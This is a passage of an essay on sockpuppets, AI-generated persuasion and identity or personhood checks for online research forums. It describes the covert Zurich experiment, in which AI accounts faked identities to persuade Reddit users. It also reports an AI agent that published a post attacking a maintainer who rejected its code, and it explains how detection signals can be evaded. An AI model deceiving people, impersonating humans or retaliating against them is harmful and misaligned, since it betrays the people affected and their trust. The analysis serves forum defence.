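Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these debates using accounts that posted only AI-generated comments. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's posting history. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the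 software generated 16 replies and picked the most promising one. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay.

The draft reports these results for the 478 posts that their authors hadn't deleted, out of 1,061:

| Version | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
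| Trained on past deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personal profiles, which caused much of the later anger, made no clear difference. The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, while human commenters chose where to reply. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the study didn't control for bots or deleted posts, so some of the users who changed their minds may have been bots.

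The team disclosed 34 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that moderators later released. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments, which won 137 deltas. In 43% of the released comments, the account claimed an identity or personal experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers normally take such claims on trust.

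The researchers told the subreddit's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. Nobody on the subreddit had exposed it before then. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and informed members on 26 April.

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, since the subreddit's rules discourage such accusations. In their notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators had to explain that members could discuss these fake accounts without breaking Rule 3. Reddit had also removed 21 of the 34 accounts before the notice appeared, leaving 13 active. The company said it had detected many of the fake accounts but did not say how.

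### Objections to the experiment

The moderators objected that nobody had consented. Their rules banned undisclosed AI, and they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also said that the team had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the ethics committee to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The team falsely told the model profiling users that they had given informed consent, in instructions that 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

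The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but initially said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

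Covert persuasion can't be tested on people who know about it, but that doesn't explain why the team didn't tell the moderators either. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) argued that expecting a refusal is never a good reason not to ask. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit.

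Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised the harm to the whole community, asking whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose without that trust. That harm extends to people who never encountered any of the 34 accounts, because they can no longer be sure that they didn't.

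### Which signals survive

Generated text directly weakens one of the 2017 signals, the similar writing that Kumar and colleagues found across an operator's accounts. The Wikipedia software relies on the same similarity. A model can give each account its own vocabulary, sentence length and level of politeness, and maintain these differences for months. Raszewski and De Kock didn't test their method against generated text, and list this as future work. A detector also needs new examples to learn a new style, and a short-lived account may never provide them.

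Network address logs show when five accounts post from one home connection, even if each account writes in a different voice. Operators can avoid detection this way by using several connections, and a banned EA Forum user wrote that the forum's checks were easy to defeat. Colleagues who share an office may also share an address, and they often read and upvote one another's posts, so they can be mistaken for sockpuppets.

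Timing is a less reliable sign of sockpuppets than it was. Software can post at any hour, and an operator can easily vary the intervals, as the Zurich team did with random delays. But accounts still have to appear in the same places to support one another.

Votes are probably the hardest signal to hide, because many operators want the extra votes. Accounts that avoid each other can't raise each other's scores. An operator who wants to change the standing of particular posts has to vote on them from several accounts, and the forum records each vote. The EA Forum's moderators could establish the 200 double votes without reading anything either account had written.

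This works only if the operator wants the accounts to help one another. The Zurich team's 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so at most 17 threads contained more than one of them. The 2017 rule requires two accounts to appear together in at least three discussions, so it would have found few or no pairs among the team's accounts. Each account tried to persuade people on its own and didn't need the others' support. An operator who wants to shift a research forum's opinion on some question could work the same way, and the voting records would show nothing unusual.

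### Software that links accounts

Language models can also help investigators recognise the same person behind different accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had all linked to their real names on LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles, then asked an AI agent with web access to work out who each person was. It correctly identified 226 (67%), got 25 wrong, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

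Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most pseudonymous users because they had chosen to make their identities public. The results were much weaker when the researchers used only film discussions on Reddit. For each of 9,781 users, they built one profile from comments in the main film community and another from comments in five smaller ones, then had software match the two. At 90% precision, it correctly matched only 8.5% of users.

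In another test, closer to ban evasion, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and searched 10,000 profiles for each person's later part. The software matched about a third of users at 99% precision. But both parts came from one account whose owner wasn't hiding anything, and every earlier part had a true match among the profiles. On a real forum, most new accounts don't belong to a banned user, so a larger share of the matches would be wrong.

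A moderator could use such a match as a reason to check the voting records, but an employer could use the same software, with only the public posts, to find out which member has been criticising the company under a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent and exact instructions for fear of misuse, though they argue that people can no longer rely on such searches taking too much work.

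Honest members may be easier to find than sockpuppets. The software works mainly from what people reveal about their lives and interests, and an operator can invent those details for each account. Someone who writes sincerely under one pseudonym for years reveals more and more true details. In the film test, the software matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

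## Checking who a participant is

Instead of inferring from votes and writing style who runs an account, a forum can ask for proof. Moderators then have to decide what they want proof of, because a check may establish any of four things:

1. A human is present, so a person and not a program completed the check.
2. That person has only one account on the forum.
3. The person is a particular individual, usually someone with a known legal name.
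4. The person has some standing in the field, such as a research job or published work.

Proving one thing about a participant rarely proves another. A passport shows someone's name but not whether they understand AI alignment, and one person can pass a test for humans five times and open five accounts. Someone who has written well-regarded posts under the same pseudonym for ten years has plenty of standing, even if nobody knows their name. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, the Georgetown researcher DiResta similarly distinguishes digital IDs, which establish someone's legal identity, from credentials that show only that someone is a person.

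A check at sign-up can't show who uses the account later. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler that sells TikTok accounts and advertises some as having already passed China's real-name verification. A member can also pass a check honestly and then give an AI agent the password.

### Six common checks

| Check | Human present | Only one account | Who the person is | Standing in the field |
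|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free email address | No | No | No | No |
| Code sent to a phone | Weak evidence | Makes extra accounts slightly more expensive | No | No |
| University or company email | Fairly good evidence | Usually, as few people have several | Often a name | Affiliation, but not skill |
| Researcher identifier, such as ORCID | Weak evidence | No, as little stops a second registration | A name the person typed in | Some, if publishers or employers have added to the record |
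| Identity document and selfie | Good evidence | Only if the checker looks for repeated faces or documents | Yes | No |
| Video call | Good evidence, though software can fake a face | Only if the caller would recognise a repeat visitor | Only if the caller knows the person | Yes, if an expert asks the questions |

Phone checks will deter casual trolls but hardly anyone willing to pay, because sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices per account of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK for the year to July 2025. The sellers aren't always reliable. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another.

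An email address at a university or AI lab is better evidence, but a first-year student and a professor may have the same kind of address. Independent researchers, whom the EA Forum invites, may not have one. Anyone can register for a researcher identifier, so having one proves little until somebody else has added to its record.

Video calls used to settle whether a human was present, but DiResta notes that people can now use voice and video filters to appear as someone else in a live conversation. An employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with colleagues who turned out to be deepfakes. Few people would go to that trouble for a forum account. A call is also the only check in the table that lets an expert ask newcomers to explain what they posted. But at ten minutes each, calls with 15 newcomers a day would take two and a half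 hours.

### What an identity check costs

A small forum that wants to check passports would normally pay a company to do it. The newcomer photographs a document and takes a selfie, and the company decides whether the document looks genuine and the faces match, then sends the forum the result. *The easiest way to verify identities*, from the payments company Stripe, lists a price of $1.50 per check, with the first 50 free. If 15 people joined every day, the forum would pay about $8,100 a year.

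Small forums have little money to spend on checking participants. In *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a discussion among forum owners, one owner priced age checks at 35p each, or £420 a year for 100 registrations a month. Servers, email and software came to about £600. The owner considered charging newcomers £1 to cover the checks, but thought 30 registrations a month was more likely, which would reduce the bill to £126 a year.

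The basic identity check doesn't necessarily stop someone from opening a second account. iDenfy, which sells identity checks, lists the detection of repeated faces and documents as a separate feature. A forum that wants one account per person would need this feature, but it reduces privacy. To recognise a returning face, the company has to keep some record of every face it has checked.

Stripe stores the documents, but the forum can still retrieve the images. Stripe's *Before going live* sensibly advises sites to keep only a reference to each check and fetch the details when needed, but anyone who steals the forum's access keys may be able to fetch them too. Because Stripe keeps its own copy, a member who wants everything deleted has to ask the forum to erase its record and then contact Stripe separately. Stripe's *Verification checks* explains that human reviewers help the software judge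 whether documents are authentic, so more people may see a document than the member expects.

Some honest people will fail the check because their document isn't supported, and others will refuse to let software compare their faces. Stripe recommends offering them another way to verify, and notes that privacy law may require an option without biometrics. If a volunteer moderator asked people to email passport photos instead, copies of their passports would be left in the moderator's inbox.

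### When the holder is breached

A similar breach affected users of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, in October 2025. Discord told The Record that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. An outside company that reviewed appeals about users' ages held the photos. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord blamed the breach on a customer service provider, 5CA, and said that it was "not a breach of Discord". That distinction does little to help users whose IDs were exposed.

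In a much larger case, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported on 1 September 2026 that a criminal marketplace was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). The sellers had offered Krebs's licence as a free sample. He compared the times on that scan, and on scans of friends' and relatives' licences, with the licence holders' travel records. Many of the scans appeared to have been made at car rental desks. This led him to IDScan, a verification company whose listed customers included the rental firm Hertz. The sellers claimed to have been copying new data for over a year, and the number of licences on sale grew by almost 400,000 in one day.

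IDScan said it learned of the breach on or around the day Krebs's article appeared. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the company confirmed the breach in a notice dated 4 September, which was hard to find because the page's code blocked search engines from listing it. The company offered free credit monitoring and soon faced several lawsuits and an FBI inquiry. Gonzales (2026) reports in *IDScan Breach Filing* that a later filing put the number of people affected at 13 million. The sellers' figure of 153 million licence scans would then mean an average of nearly 12 per person, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

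Most victims of such a breach can watch their bank accounts and replace their licences. People hiding from a violent partner are in much more danger, a security researcher told Krebs, because they can't change their faces enough to fool image-matching software. If the thieves also got hold of a forum's records, they could connect a passport to a pseudonym. Stolen licences also make future checks less reliable, because sockpuppet operators can buy genuine documents belonging to other people, which leaves the selfie as the only obstacle.

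A forum can avoid most of this by not collecting documents, and UK law doesn't force a small research forum to ask for them. Section 64 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires "Category 1" services to offer every adult user the option to verify their identity, but they can use any method, including one that doesn't involve documents. Ofcom, the regulator, published draft rules for these services in July 2026, and SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) gives Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat as examples. Smaller forums still have to deal with illegal content and protect children. They also have to check ages if they carry pornography, but Bennett School (2025) points out that the Act leaves the method to them.

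### Pseudonyms and throwaway accounts

The EA Forum encourages real names but doesn't require them. Members may have several accounts, as long as they don't vote twice on the same item or use two accounts to express the same opinion. The rules forbid revealing an anonymous member's name. They also ask people not to make a habit of using throwaway accounts, which someone opens for one purpose and then abandons. A throwaway account has almost no reputation to lose, unlike a long-lived pseudonym.

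Readers can judge an abstract argument without knowing who made it. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan once solved part of an open problem in combinatorics while discussing the order in which to watch an anime series. Mathematicians later checked the proof and published it, crediting "Anonymous 4chan Poster". Hiding a name can even make readers more critical. In *Good Reasons for Alts* (2024), jefftk suggests that a highly respected member might want a second account for idle thoughts, so that readers don't take those thoughts too seriously.

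Other members could be harmed if they were identified. *Why I will not be participating in the draft amnesty*, an EA Forum post, imagines a malaria expert who has supported LGBT inclusion on the forum, can't delete the old posts, and later needs to work in a country where that support is dangerous. A more ordinary case is an employee of an AI company who thinks a safety test was rushed and could end their career there by saying so under their own name. A pseudonym helps, but only five colleagues may know the details that would make the claim convincing, so the employee has to choose between being vague and being identifiable. Software that links accounts by their writing makes that choice harder.

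In February 2023, EA Forum members argued about how often people need to post anonymously. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* described the accounts as a sign that the community was failing in some way, and asked members to fix whatever made people afraid. Some commenters doubted that there was much to fear. One suspected that each anonymous post mentioning retaliation made the next author more nervous. Staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said that they hired mainly on test tasks and didn't hold unpopular comments against anyone. Others pointed, as a reason to worry, to a proposal, since scrapped, to score conference attendees partly on how well they fitted the movement. One commenter admitted that the only evidence anybody had was "anecdotes and vibes".

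People worried about exposure outside the movement as well as employers within it. One person had switched to a throwaway account because of journalists and search results, but was happy to express the same opinions in person at a local group. Another worked in a profession where reputation mattered, and warned that a real-name norm would leave the discussion to "professional EAs". For an AI safety forum, that would mean losing some of the outsiders most likely to disagree with the people who fund and run the field.

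The case against throwaway accounts is strongest when they make accusations. The accuser can damage someone's reputation without risking their own, and readers can't tell whether three accusers are three people. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* was written anonymously by an employee of an organisation in the movement who feared losing funding or being blacklisted. Among other complaints, it claimed that a conference had gone into debt and that a major funder had bailed it out. The lead organiser replied under their own name with the dates of three grant approvals, all before the event, and the author withdrew the claim. Readers learned the truth because the accusation was specific enough to check, but the organisers had to defend themselves in public against an anonymous accuser.

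Defenders of throwaways reply that an anonymous accusation can be useful even if nobody should act on it alone. Two people who have each seen one odd incident may read it, realise theirs weren't isolated, and come forward. When a sceptic asked for an example, a member named a case in which anonymous accounts had led to someone's removal. The sceptic answered that insiders had known who wrote them. If so, the accusers had some accountability. The case would then support a compromise that both sides could probably accept, in which the accuser gives their name to a trusted person, who looks into the claim and repeats it publicly if it holds up. The accuser would still depend on that person to keep their name secret.

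### Would real names solve the problem?

Requiring real names would make sockpuppets harder to run. The Zurich researchers used 34 accounts on r/changemyview. If the forum had checked identity documents and searched for duplicates, they would have needed documents from 34 people. A real-name rule would also stop most people from escaping a bad record by opening a new account, which was Friedman and Resnick's worry about pseudonyms that are easy to replace.

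Checking every newcomer's identity would mostly burden honest people. Suppose 1,000 accounts open in a year and 10 of them are sockpuppets. If only 5% of the honest newcomers refuse to show a passport, the forum loses about 50 people to stop 10 accounts. Moderators could instead ask for proof only when an account's voting record looks suspicious. If they asked the owners of 20 accounts, Stripe's checks would cost $30 at full price, and nobody else would have to share documents. A refusal wouldn't prove that an account is a sockpuppet, since a pseudonymous critic might also refuse, but moderators could suspend the account's voting rights and let the person keep posting.

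Requiring real names would do less to shrink the queue of generated posts, because many of the people who send LessWrong their chatbot discoveries would be proud to sign them. Real names also deter carelessness only in people who care what the field thinks of them. A researcher who hopes to be hired has a lot to lose from a bad post, but a retired engineer in another country may have nothing to lose. A pseudonymous member with years of good posts may have more at stake on the forum than either.

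A participant's name does not show who wrote the words. Claude drafted an essay that appeared under Buck Shlegeris's name. DiResta describes a group chat in which a member had given an AI agent access to his WhatsApp account, and the agent answered a thread on his behalf. The others knew whose account it was, but they noticed that the agent wrote quite differently from its owner. When they asked, it acknowledged that it was a bot. The moderator removed it and made the chat humans-only. An identity check on the owner would have found nothing wrong, and an agent that had copied his style might have stayed for months.

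The check would still have some value, because people would know whom to blame. DiResta reports another case, in which an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned the code down, the agent published a blog post calling him weak and insecure. The person running the agent was hard to trace and never had to take responsibility. If the project had required contributors to verify their names, the agent could still have written the code and the post, but Shambaugh could have complained directly to the person running it.

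## Proof of personhood: one account per human

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that no two accounts belong to the same human. That is all moderators need to know to stop someone from voting five times. Recent proposals use cryptography to show it without revealing who the human is.

### The Sybil attack

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, examined how one operator can pose as many in networks of computers that store files for one another. A file copied to five machines survives the loss of one, unless all five are the same machine under different names. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, a large network can't rule this out under realistic conditions.

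In Douceur's model, each computer sees only messages, so it can't look at the others and count them. It can only set a test that two machines could pass together and one machine couldn't pass alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Such tests have several weaknesses:

- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass *ρ* tests at once, and so hold *ρ* identities.
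- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another with the same machine, without limit.
- If newcomers get in when *q* accepted members vouch for them, an attacker who controls *q* identities can admit any number of others.
- If members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different name to each group of *q* members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, that makes 20 names.

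An application essay for new forum members is a test of this kind. If an honest newcomer can spare an hour for it, and an operator can use a language model to produce 50 passable essays in that hour, then *ρ* is 50. Forums also admit people one at a time, so even an operator with no special tools can apply again with a new essay the next day.

Many forums already depend on an outside authority to limit accounts. A code sent to a phone limits them only because phone companies limit numbers, and a check on network addresses relies on the organizations that assign them. Douceur warned that an unrelated change to such a system can remove the protection. Even a proper certifying authority must ensure that each person gets exactly one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for that.

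### One credential, and a different tag on every site

*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 proposal by Adler, Hitzig, DiResta and 29 others, describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government or a non-profit organisation, gives each person at most one and cannot use it to track them. In 2024, AI systems couldn't pass as people offline or break strong cryptography, and the design protects a forum only as long as both limits hold.

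One version would work like this:

1. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The person satisfies the issuer that they are human and have no credential from it yet, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. The secret key stays on the phone.
2. When the person joins a forum, the phone proves that it holds the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one.
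3. The phone also calculates a tag from the secret key and the forum's name, and proves that it did so correctly. The same person always gets the same tag on that forum, so a second sign-up stands out. On another site, the name is different and so is the tag.

The second step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As a small example, suppose a public key is 2 raised to the power of the secret key, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. If Alice's secret key is 7, her public key is 13, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Anyone could find the secret by trial and error with numbers this small, but working backwards should be infeasible with numbers hundreds of digits long.

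To prove that she knows the secret, Alice picks a random number, say 5, and sends the forum the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The forum's software replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3. Alice answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which she can shorten to 4 because the remainders repeat every 11 powers. The software then checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder, which here is 16.

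Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 challenges, so a bluff would usually fail. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a bluff has practically no chance. The exchange also reveals nothing about the secret, because the forum could have produced an equally valid exchange alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then working out an opening number to fit.

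Alice can use that last fact to hide which key is hers. She makes up an exchange for every other key on the list and carries out a real one for her own. The forum sends one challenge, and the challenges in all the exchanges must add up to it. Alice can choose all but one of them in advance, so at least one exchange must be real, but the forum can't tell which. For long lists, newer proofs do the same in much less space.

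The tag comes from a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. Designers of digital cash used the same idea to stop people from spending a coin twice. Even if the forum and the issuer combined their records, they couldn't use the tag to identify Alice.

Other clues might identify Alice. If the issuer records when it added each key, and a new member joins the forum a minute after Alice enrolled, the timing points to her. Her browser and writing style can also identify her, as the experiments with Hacker News users suggest. If the issuer has only 40 members, each of them is hidden among only 40 people.

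### Bans, votes and anonymous accounts

Tags would help most with people who come back after a ban. LessWrong's serial downvoter kept opening new accounts for two years. If each account had required a tag, moderators could have blocked the tag, and the user would have needed somebody else's credential to return. Such a tag is close to the single, unreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick wanted each community to give each member. Adler and colleagues add that people who break a rule by accident would suffer too, because they couldn't quietly start again. A forum with permanent bans would therefore need clearer rules and a better way to appeal.

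A forum could also calculate a separate tag for each vote from the voter's secret key and the post's address. The software would then reject a second vote on the same post by the same person, from any account. That suits the EA Forum's rules, which allow several accounts but forbid double voting. Moderators could enforce the rule without looking at anyone's voting history, and the software would have rejected the first double vote by the user who voted twice on more than 200 items.

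This privacy would prevent the forum from noticing that one person has downvoted everything a rival ever wrote, because nobody could connect that person's votes on different posts. The phone would also have to prove the voter's karma so that the forum could weight the vote correctly.

Proof of personhood could make anonymous accounts more credible. Adler and colleagues note that a site could allow a fixed number of accounts per credential, such as three, with no visible link between them. If a forum gave each person one ordinary account and one anonymous one, three anonymous accusers would have to be three people, unless someone had lent out a credential. The dissertation *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* describes ways to track anonymous users' reputations and block those who misbehave. An employee at an AI company might then be able to post a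 warning anonymously and show that it came from a member in good standing.

### How an issuer spots a second application

All of this depends on the issuer noticing when someone applies twice. The main methods differ in whom they reach, what they reveal and how people can cheat them.

| Method | Who can enrol | What the issuer may learn | How someone could get several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris or face scan | Almost anyone who can reach a scanner | A measurement of a body part that the person can't replace | Pay other people to visit the scanner |
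| Government document or digital wallet | Most people, but not the roughly 850 million without official ID | Usually a legal name | Buy or borrow documents, or use passports from two countries |
| In-person event | People who can travel to it | A face, but no name | Bring paid companions |
| Social graph (who knows whom) | People with contacts already in the system | Their relationships | Join through separate circles of friends |

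Identity documents are the easiest starting point because governments have already done much of the checking. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a driving licence. Software can turn this data into an anonymous credential. The government of British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and the European Union's digital identity wallets could be another starting point. An issuer can record that it has accepted a particular document without recording which credential it gave in return.

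In-person events, sometimes called "pseudonym parties", need no documents. Everyone gathers at the same time and collects one credential, and nobody can be in two rooms at once. This meets Douceur's requirement that the tests happen simultaneously. These events suit researchers who already attend the same conference, but not an independent researcher who can't afford the flight.

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the best-known biometric scheme. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face, calculates a code from the iris, and checks that the code is new. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* cites the company as saying that the Orb then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone.

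Not every World ID involves an Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document and an iris scan. Each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require. A forum that accepted selfies would get much weaker evidence, since AI tools can fake them.

Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By 2026 it had 25 million users, according to Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users*. That is about 0.3% of the world's population, and some of those users may never have visited an Orb. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but the company's "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Rival schemes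 were much smaller when they last reported figures. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

Regulators have objected to the way World collects biometric data. By March 2026, at least six countries had banned or fined the project or ordered it to delete data, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman's Iris-Scanning Company Now Wants to Verify Who's Behind Your AI* (2026). Governments had lifted some earlier restrictions by 2024. A forum with members in many countries can't assume that every member will be able to enrol, or that those who can enrol today will be able to renew next year.

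### The price of twenty votes

Suppose an operator wants 20 votes on a forum that allows one account per credential. The operator has to find 20 people who will lend their credentials at some price *r*, so the votes cost about 20*r*. The protection is therefore worth little if *r* is small. Prices for similar goods give a rough idea of what it might be:

| Item | Price each | Price for 20 |
|---|---|---|
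| Upvote on Reddit, 2026 | $0.02 | $0.40 |
| Phone-verified account, US, year to July 2025 | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| Verified World account, lowest reported price, 2026 | $0.50 | $10 |
| Reward for keeping one Idena account, every few weeks | $2 to $14 | $40 to $280 |
| Iris scan on offer for use with Worldcoin, 2023 | under $30 | under $600 |

The Reddit price, about 40 cents to lift a planted post to where chatbots will quote it, comes from Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The two World prices are uncertain. Crypto News Navigator attributes the 50-cent figure to ZachXBT, a blockchain investigator. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* says it was unclear whether the iris scans were genuine or had worked. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases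 of fraud involving World IDs.

The best evidence comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network whose members earned rewards by passing tests every few weeks to prove that each of them was a unique human. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. The tests kept out bots, but "puppeteers" recruited real people to take them, then used those people's secret keys to control the accounts. Some recruits were paid, and others apparently got nothing. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%.

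Rewards of only $2 to $14 per account made this worthwhile. Puppeteers who wanted a profit must have paid less than that, so *r* was probably a few dollars at most.

The price could be even lower for a research forum. Adler and colleagues expect limits to make credentials expensive, because people will hesitate to sell the only one they have. But someone who will never visit LessWrong loses nothing by lending a credential for use there. They can keep the secret key on their own phone, approve one sign-up, and still use the credential everywhere else. They can also rent it to a different operator for each of a hundred other forums. The price then has to cover only a minute of the lender's time and the broker's fee.

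The cost per vote also depends on how often the forum checks credentials. If it checks only at sign-up, the operator pays once and can use the accounts until moderators notice. With *r* at $5 per account, 20 accounts cost $100. That works out to $10 per post if the accounts last for ten posts, but $50 per post if moderators catch them after two. If the bans are permanent, the operator can't use those 20 people again and has to pay for new ones. Credentials therefore work best on forums whose moderators are already good at spotting suspicious votes.

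Whether buying votes on a small forum is worth $100 depends on who reads it. Suppose a researcher is applying for a $50,000 grant and thinks a popular post would raise their chance of success by one percentage point. The post is then worth $500 to them, so buying 20 votes is profitable unless *r*, the price per credential, exceeds $25. On a quiet day, four extra votes may be enough to make a mediocre post look good, and four credentials at $5 each cost $20.

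Few members would find a broker, pay strangers for their credentials and risk exposure. Most of the people the EA Forum's moderators have caught voting twice needed only a second free account, which takes a few minutes to open. Requiring credentials would probably stop most of this casual cheating. But a company or government with a strong interest in what AI safety researchers believe could easily afford the expense.

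### Renewals, agents and lost phones

One answer to renting is to make people prove repeatedly that they still hold their credentials. Adler and colleagues include expiry or regular checks among their basic requirements. But Idena's members had to prove themselves again every few weeks, and the puppeteers had them do it. Renewal helps by making whoever rents a credential pay repeatedly instead of once, but it also annoys every honest member. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that keeping out false identities can't be separated from the harder problem of stopping real people from colluding.

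Adler and colleagues accept that a site would have trouble noticing when a verified member hands an account to an AI agent, though an account active at all hours would be suspicious. They reply that the credential limits the scale, because one person can hand over only one account. That is a reasonable answer for spam and vote rigging, but it is less reassuring when a single persuasive agent can do harm alone, as each of the Zurich accounts did on r/changemyview.

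Agents could instead carry proof that a real person is behind them. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets people who have had an iris scan delegate their World ID to an agent. If the agent that insulted Scott Shambaugh had needed such a credential, matplotlib could have blocked every later agent from the same operator. Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to complain to, because the credential hides the operator's name.

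People without documents, or without a scanner nearby, can't easily enrol. The usual solution is to accept several kinds of credential and keep them optional, but once most members have one, readers may start to discount anyone who doesn't. Accepting several issuers also weakens the limit of one account per person. If a forum accepts three issuers and can't tell when one person has used all of them, each person can have three accounts, and an operator can get 20 votes with the help of seven people.

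A single issuer would have too much power, though. It could secretly create false credentials for its own use, or a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Outside audits and published code reduce the risk of false credentials but don't remove it. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that a for-profit company with venture capital and powerful partners is behind World. Altman, who co-founded that company, also runs OpenAI, so an AI safety forum that relied on World alone would make OpenAI's critics depend on his company for their right to vote. Several people who worked at OpenAI co-wrote the personhood credentials proposal, and its acknowledgments include an employee of World's developer, but it says it endorses no particular scheme.

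If the issuer keeps no record of which credential belongs to whom, it can't tell which one to cancel when someone's phone is lost or stolen. Keeping a record would solve that problem, but thieves or governments may get hold of it. Backup codes help careful people, and short expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

If a replacement for a lost or stolen credential comes with a new secret key, it produces new tags, so a banned member can return by claiming to have lost the old one. No cryptographic proof can show whether the loss was real. If the replacement keeps the old key, a thief may still be able to use it. The issuer therefore has to make replacement easy enough for honest people but slow or rare enough that it doesn't become a way around bans.

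### Adding relationships to the credential

A credential can establish that a newcomer is a unique person, but an expert forum would also like to know whether anyone in the field has met them. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds a second type of credential for this, which people issue to one another. Biometric Update's *First Person Credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood* describes these relationship credentials as cryptographic proof of a real trust relationship. A user's phone can combine both types in a zero-knowledge proof, together with facts such as age or affiliation.

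A doctoral student could then, in principle, prove to a forum that they are one person, belong to a university, and have worked with two established researchers, without naming themselves, the university, or the researchers. That would help pseudonymous newcomers, who currently have to choose between revealing their credentials and having none. The student could also criticize their supervisor without the forum's staff knowing who they are.

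Choudhuri and colleagues also define exactly what such a system should guarantee, which earlier proposals mostly described in words. Cryptographers do this by imagining a perfect referee whom everyone trusts, then proving that the real system reveals no more, and allows no more cheating, than the referee would. The guarantees cover resistance to false identities, the accuracy of the attributes, and the impossibility of linking a person's activity in different places. They can't cover whether the issuer checked people properly, or whether two friends told the truth about working together.

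A forum wouldn't need a government or an iris scanner for the basic credential. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, which describes a demonstration of the same two types, says that companies, universities and communities can issue personhood credentials to their own members. A research conference could give one to each of its 500 attendees when they collect their badges. Attendees would be harder to persuade to rent out their credentials than distant strangers, since many would care about the forum and have colleagues who might find out. The forum would still need another way to admit everyone else.

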